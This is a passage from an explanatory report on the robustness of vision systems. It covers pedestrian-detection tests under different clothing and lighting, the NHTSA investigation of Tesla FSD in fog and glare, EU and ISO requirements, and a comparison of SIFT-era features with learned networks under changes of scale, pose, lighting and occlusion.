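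Clothing complicates the picture. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes tests of three 2023 models at the same speed, with four outfits and three levels of road lighting. The average reduction in speed before the car reached the dummy, with low-beam headlights, was:

| Car and road lighting | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothing |
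|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

For the Mazda, the effect of road lighting clearly depended on the dummy's clothing. Lighting of 20 lux raised the car's average speed reduction from 30% to 84% when the dummy wore black, but lowered it from 38% to 32% when the dummy wore white. Testing with only one outfit would have given the wrong idea of the effect of lighting with the other.

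Reflective strips on the arms and legs help human drivers recognise a moving person, but neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for a pedestrian wearing them. The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped in every run except one, with reflective strips at 10 lux, in which it slowed by 82%. AAA also found mixed results at night, when high-visibility clothing improved avoidance in some cases and led to complete loss of detection in others. It found no harm from such clothing by day.

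IIHS says it is not clear why the two cars failed. The camera may have recorded a poor image, the classifier may have mislabelled a good one, or the software may have recognised the pedestrian but been too cautious about braking. Cars also use different sensors. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* describes an earlier night-time test of eight cars, including some with one camera, some with two, some with a camera and radar, and one with radar alone. A car can therefore stop even if its image classifier fails, or hit the dummy even if the classifier is right.

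To find out what the car's classifier did, the tester needs the camera images and the classifier's output for each one. The tester can then run the same images through the classifier again with the strips painted out. Unlike a set of photographs, track tests also show whether the car reacts in time. A classifier that recognises the dummy only within 5 m may score well on photographs but be of no use at 25 mph.

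### Driver assistance in fog and glare

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), bases its investigations on crashes on public roads. In October 2024 it opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving system (FSD) after a car using FSD struck and killed a pedestrian. FSD uses cameras to steer and brake while the driver supervises. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026 and that it now covers more than 3.2 million vehicles.

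NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD focuses on the part of the system that should detect when fog, dust or low sun impairs the cameras and warn the driver. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's finding that, in the crashes it reviewed, the warning came immediately before the crash or not at all. The system had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla later updated the warning function, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

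The investigation was still open in July 2026. NHTSA had sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due by 12 August, according to *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 快科技. At the end of this stage, either there is a recall or the case is closed.

Nine crashes do not give a failure rate, because nobody has published how often cars used FSD in similar conditions without crashing. According to Jalopnik, NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting of crashes. The crashes also don't show whether a classifier mislabeled an object, since the system could instead have failed to detect, track or react to it.

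The test plan could also cover how well the system decides whether the view is good enough. This decision is a binary classification and needs its own failure limits. A missed warning leaves the driver unprepared, and if false warnings are frequent, drivers learn to ignore the warning. For the town-road system, the company could add fog and low sun to the test images, even though they lie outside the design domain, and measure how many seconds of warning the driver gets before the sign becomes unreadable.

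### What the law and the standards ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their lifecycle. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from its environment, and the provider must take suitable measures against attacks such as adversarial examples. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. Neither article sets a numerical threshold or mentions scale, lighting or occlusion.

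An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as safety components in road traffic management, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

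The Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle approval rules, so Article 15 does not bind carmakers directly. A roadside camera that helps control traffic could therefore fall under Article 15, while the sign reader in a car does not. However, the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under the vehicle laws.

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, is closer to the town-road example. It covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, for instance because a sensor or algorithm performs too poorly for the situation. Missing a stop sign because of low sun would be a typical case. Under the standard, developers identify the conditions that could trigger such a hazard, test the known ones, search for unknown ones and keep monitoring the system once it is on the road. Its published scope does not name scale, lighting or occlusion, so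 developers have to derive these conditions from the intended use.

ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks in general. Part 1, a 2021 technical report, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods for assessing it. Part 2, published in 2023, explains how to choose and use formal methods, which are meant to prove that an output stays within set limits for every input in a defined range. Neither part's published scope names scale, lighting or occlusion. A developer could, for example, define the range as all brightness factors between 0.5 and 2. A proof would then cover every value in that range, whereas a test covers only the values chosen, but the proof would hold only for the change as described mathematically. A branch moving in front of a sign at night is harder to describe mathematically than a multiplication of pixel values.

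## What the older failures predict about learned classifiers

Most of the pipelines that scored above 60% on Caltech-101 did no better than a simple filter model once Pinto and colleagues varied the position, size and pose of the objects. Learned classifiers now score far higher on much larger collections of photographs. An argument with three premises leads from the older failures to a doubt about the newer scores:

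1. The older pipelines scored well largely because simple statistics of local features predicted the labels in the photographs that researchers used.
2. Learned classifiers train on photographs with similar regularities.
3. If a change is absent from the training images, training gives a network no reason to prefer cues that survive it.

The conclusion is that a high score on ordinary photographs again overstates the classifier's invariance. Three separate predictions tend to get mixed up here:

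- Scores overstate robustness. A classifier that reads 95% of ordinary stop signs will read clearly fewer under some harmless change.
- Failures lie outside the variation that designers built in or training images contained. If all the training photographs show upright signs by day, the classifier will fail on tilted signs and at night.
- Failures take the same form as before. The changes that defeated SIFT and HOG pipelines will also defeat neural networks.

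### Objections to the premises

The V1-like filter model supports the claim about the older pipelines, since it scored well on Caltech-101 without any step for handling position, size or pose. But the later failures also occurred because the fixed image measurements could not separate the categories, so extra training images with the same variation as the test images hardly helped. A learned classifier can change its measurements when the training images vary, so it need not fail for this second reason.

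The main objection to the second premise is that training data has grown. Caltech-101 has about 9,000 photographs, while some CLIP-type models are trained on two billion far more varied web images. BagNet's results show that small patches predict most ImageNet labels, but nobody has shown the same for web collections of this size. But more images do not guarantee coverage. In the rendered test by Ibrahim and colleagues, the model trained on two billion images lost as much accuracy under changes in size as the one trained on 400 million.

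Combinations of changes are harder to cover than single ones. Suppose that 1% of stop-sign photographs show the sign at night, 1% show it from far away and 5% show it behind leaves. If these conditions are independent, a collection of 10,000 stop-sign photographs will contain about 100 taken at night, but on average only 0.05 that meet all three conditions.

The third premise follows from what training measures. Training adjusts a classifier f to lower its average error ℓ on n labelled images:

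L(f) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

If two classifiers f and g give the same outputs on all n images, they have the same loss L on those images, however much they differ elsewhere. Suppose f recognises stop signs by their upright white letters and g by their octagonal shape. Both can classify every photograph of an upright sign correctly, but only g recognises a sign that has been knocked sideways.

Other parts of the training can still distinguish f from g. Augmentation can add the missing change, so that once a program rotates the training images at random, f makes errors and g does not. The premise is therefore weak for changes that a developer can program, such as rotation or recolouring, and stronger for changes that are hard to imitate, such as a view of an object's unseen side. Imitated changes can also differ from real ones in ways that matter. For example, heavy augmentation raised accuracy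 on ImageNet-C but not on the real camera exposures of ImageNet-ES.

Attention across the whole image makes it easier for a vision transformer to use the octagon as a cue, but the training error still does not favour the octagon over the letters. In the IRUO study, DeiT-B and ViT-B scored very differently on objects partly covered by black boxes, which indicates that attention alone does not determine how well a network handles missing parts.

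### Old and new features on the same rendered objects

Giving older and learned features the same images tests the analogy directly. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (Cadieu, Hong and colleagues, 2014) did this with 1,960 rendered images of 49 objects from seven categories. The objects varied in size by a factor of four, appeared anywhere in the frame and could face in any direction. Each image had a different, unrelated photograph as its background.

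The older models were a V1-like model, a V2-like model that imitates the next stage of the visual cortex, and a version of HMAX, a layered model of the visual system. This version uses sparse localized features, the design that had done best among the five pipelines in the 2011 test. The learned models were three CNNs, including AlexNet, whose developers had not used any of the test images.

Cadieu and colleagues fitted a decision rule to each set of features and varied how complicated the rule could be. They scored it on images left out of the fitting:

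precision = 1 − normalised mean squared error

On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the V1-like and V2-like models stayed near 0 however complicated the rule was, and HMAX did only slightly better. All three CNNs did far better, with the best precision above 0.5. The ranking was similar with a linear SVM.

This is strong evidence that the older failures do not simply carry over to neural networks. Features learned mainly from photographs still separated rendered objects under variation that caused the best older design to fail. However, the decision rule was trained on varied images, so the experiment does not show how a classifier performs when no part of it has been trained on that variation. The experiment also did not test changes in lighting or occlusion, and none of the older models was a SIFT or HOG pipeline.

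It is unclear why the CNNs did better than the older models. They had more layers (seven to nine, compared with three or four) and had learned from far more labelled images. But the amount of training data did not determine the ranking among the CNNs, since a later network trained only on the standard 1,000-class collection did better than AlexNet, which had trained on about 15 million images. The later network averaged its features over ten crops of each image, which may have helped with objects away from the centre.

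### Whether the networks make the old mistakes

Two systems can have similar accuracy but fail on different images. Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior*, therefore compared patterns of errors. They rendered 24 objects on unrelated backgrounds, varying position, size and pose. They showed the images for a tenth of a second each to 1,472 people and five macaques, who then chose between two objects. They gave the same tasks to CNNs from AlexNet to Inception-v3, and to pixel and V1-like baselines.

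They measured how closely a model m follows the human pattern h with a correlation that corrects for random variation in the answers:

consistency = r(m, h) / √(r(m, m) · r(h, h))

Each term under the root is the correlation between two halves of one system's data. A model that reproduces the human pattern exactly should score 1, even if individual answers vary at random.

Consistency with people on which pairs of objects are hard to tell apart was 0.41 for pixels, 0.57 for the V1-like model, 0.77 for the macaques and above 0.8 for every CNN. The CNNs thus confused the same objects as people, while the older baselines did so much less. But when Rajalingham and colleagues looked at which images of an object were harder than others, the best CNN scored only 0.62, compared with 0.77 for the macaques and 0.96 for a separate group of people.

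The researchers then examined the part of each network's image-by-image pattern that human behaviour did not predict. Copies of Inception-v3 that differed only in their starting weights and the order of training images shared 79% of the variation in this part. CNNs with other architectures shared 70% of it with Inception-v3. When the researchers kept the architecture and added training on rendered images, the share fell to 57%. Changing the training images therefore altered the errors more than changing the architecture did, which fits the argument's emphasis on data. All the networks were CNNs, so the comparison does not extend to transformers.

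The CNNs' errors do not seem to simply repeat the older ones, since object size, distance from the centre, pose and contrast together explained only about 10% of the networks' departures from the human pattern. On average, people, macaques and Inception-v3 all did better with large, central objects in a familiar pose. Rajalingham and colleagues suspect that the network did so because it was trained on photographs that people had framed around the object. Some images of small, off-centre or unusually posed objects may also simply be harder, since people did worse on them too.

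### Image matching, where SIFT held up

In image matching, a program has to find the same physical point in two photographs. There are no categories, so the background cannot give away a label. Schönberger, Hardmeier and colleagues (2017), in *Comparative Evaluation of Hand-Crafted and Learned Local Features*, compared SIFT and two improved versions of it with four learned descriptors. One improved version, DSP-SIFT, combines gradients from patches of several sizes around each spot. The table shows the share of detected spots that ended up in a correct match, in percent:

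| Change | SIFT | DSP-SIFT | ConvOpt (learned) | DeepDesc (learned) | TFeat (learned) | LIFT (learned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 32.8 | 34.9 | 31.8 | 9.1 | 30.5 | 34.2 |
| Scale | 11.7 | 22.8 | 22.6 | 21.3 | 20.7 | 18.2 |
| Rotation | 12.8 | 17.2 | 9.7 | 11.6 | 8.5 | 0.9 |
| Blur | 3.7 | 6.8 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Day to night | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

LIFT almost completely failed under rotation, which Schönberger and colleagues attribute to its training on mostly upright internet photographs. SIFT needs no tilted training images because it has a built-in orientation step. DeepDesc has a similar weakness under exposure changes, which SIFT is designed to handle.

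Except under rotation, DSP-SIFT beat the best learned descriptor only narrowly, and ConvOpt was slightly ahead when the lighting changed from day to night. The learned descriptors clearly beat plain SIFT under changes of scale, so comparing a new method only with plain SIFT would have made learning look more useful than it was.

The study also used the matches to reconstruct scenes in 3D. DSP-SIFT placed 1,583 of 2,364 photographs of the Roman Forum in the model, while LIFT placed 1,434, even though it had been trained on that scene. The learned method TFeat placed the most photographs of a university campus taken in different seasons and at different times of day, with 5,428 of 6,514, compared with 4,999 for SIFT.

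### Later rematches

The 2020 benchmark *Image Matching across Wide Baselines* also warns against comparing new methods with poorly tuned old ones. It found that the gap "narrows dramatically" once researchers tune the old methods properly.

By 2025 learned methods clearly outperformed SIFT on harder image pairs. *To Glue or Not to Glue?* (Gaisbauer, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) compared SIFT with several learned systems, including SuperPoint, which finds and describes points in an image, combined with LightGlue, a transformer that matches them. On HPatches, a set of flat scenes and scenes photographed from one position, SIFT scored 0.66 and the learned systems scored between 0.65 and 0.74. A harder test was to recover the relative camera pose from photographs of landmarks taken from widely separated viewpoints. SIFT scored 0.45 on this test and SuperPoint with LightGlue scored 0.68, on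 a scale where 1 is perfect and errors above 10° score zero.

The landmark photographs came from the same large collection as LightGlue's training images, which may have helped LightGlue. A third test paired 622 street photographs with flattened pictures of façades from a 3D city model. SIFT found no usable matches on average, while SuperPoint with LightGlue found 12. The learned features did better than the designed ones on a kind of image absent from their training, but they still solved few of the pairs, partly because the city model and the camera positions disagreed by tens of centimetres.

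Sivakumar, Rahman and Matta (2026), in *PySIFT*, argue for keeping SIFT and replacing only the matcher where necessary. They replaced parts of their own improved SIFT with learned ones and scored the recovered camera pose on landmark pairs, again with a limit of 10°:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Improved SIFT | 0.288 |
| With learned orientation | 0.253 |
| With learned descriptor | 0.189 |
| With LightGlue as the matcher | 0.286 |
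| SuperPoint without LightGlue | 0.216 |

The last row is a weak test of learned methods because Sivakumar and colleagues ran SuperPoint without its usual matcher. With LightGlue on HPatches, SuperPoint beat their system 0.975 to 0.919 on a measure of matching accuracy. The missing matcher may explain why SuperPoint lost here and won in the 2025 study. But LightGlue did not help the improved SIFT, and the two studies also used different image pairs and estimation methods, so the cause is uncertain.

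*Cross-View Feature Matching* (Du, Lu and colleagues, 2026) surveys a field that has largely moved to learned methods, but it still lists limited generalisation to new kinds of images as an open problem. It notes that many learned matchers with strong benchmark scores do worse in unfamiliar environments. These results show that learned features can fail under conditions that designed features handle, but they don't establish how an image classifier will behave, since a classifier has to group different objects under one label.

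### Reading an invariance and measuring one

The main weakness of the analogy is that a designed invariance can be worked out from the algorithm. For SIFT, it can be proved algebraically that a uniform change of brightness or contrast leaves every patch's descriptor unchanged, as long as the camera does not clip the values. A test then checks whether the program works as designed. In an example from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a photograph rotated by 35° and shrunk to 0.7 times its size still gave 191 matches, of which 175 were correct.

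Tests are usually the only evidence of how robust a learned descriptor is. They cover only the images and settings tested, and applying the results more widely assumes that similar cases behave alike. That assumption can fail badly. Madan and colleagues, for example, found errors after very small camera movements. It was also not obvious from DeepDesc's filters that they would fail when the exposure changed.

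The contrast has limits on both sides. An invariance in one component may not survive in the whole pipeline, as the grid-based SIFT version in the 2011 test showed. A developer can also build an exact invariance into a learned classifier. Let R turn a square image by 90°, and average the network's class scores f over the four orientations:

g(x) = ¼ · [f(x) + f(Rx) + f(R²x) + f(R³x)]

Four quarter turns restore the original image, so g(Rx) contains the same four terms as g(x) in a different order, and g(Rx) = g(x) whatever the network f has learned. The proof does not cover a turn of 45°, and it does not guarantee that the label is correct. On handwritten digits, g would give a 6 the same scores as that 6 turned upside down, which looks like a 9.

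### How the three predictions fared

The prediction that ordinary scores overstate robustness has held up best, though the size of the error varies greatly between networks. On the screen captures of ImageNet-ES, ResNet-50 lost more than half of its accuracy under automatic exposure, while the largest DINOv2 lost only about a tenth. A network's fall in accuracy also needs to be compared with that of people. In the IRUO study, heavy occlusion reduced the best network's accuracy hardly more than it reduced people's, so the network's ordinary score was about as misleading as theirs.

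The evidence for the second prediction is mixed. LIFT failed under rotations missing from its training images. In the rendered test by Ibrahim and colleagues, the networks handled shifts and recolouring, which ordinary training imitates, much better than new poses. Training on size variation in some classes also didn't help with most of the others. But Madan and colleagues found errors well inside the training range, and the CNNs in the 2014 comparison transferred well from photographs to rendered objects.

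This prediction is also hard to test on web-trained models. Nobody can list all the variation in two billion images, so if a model classifies foggy images correctly, one can always say that its training set must have included enough of them. A fair test requires recording the variation in the training images before anyone looks at the model's errors.

The prediction that failures take the same form as before has the least support. Shifts of the object across the frame were a problem for the grid-based SIFT pipeline, but they lowered the scores of the networks tested by Ibrahim and colleagues by only a few points. Rotation in depth, however, was hard for most of the older features and is still hard for networks. In the matching study, all the descriptors, designed or learned, did poorly under blur, large changes of viewpoint and the change from day to night. But older and learned methods need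 not fail for the same reason. Blur and darkness destroy information that any method needs, and people are also less accurate when an object is in an unusual pose.
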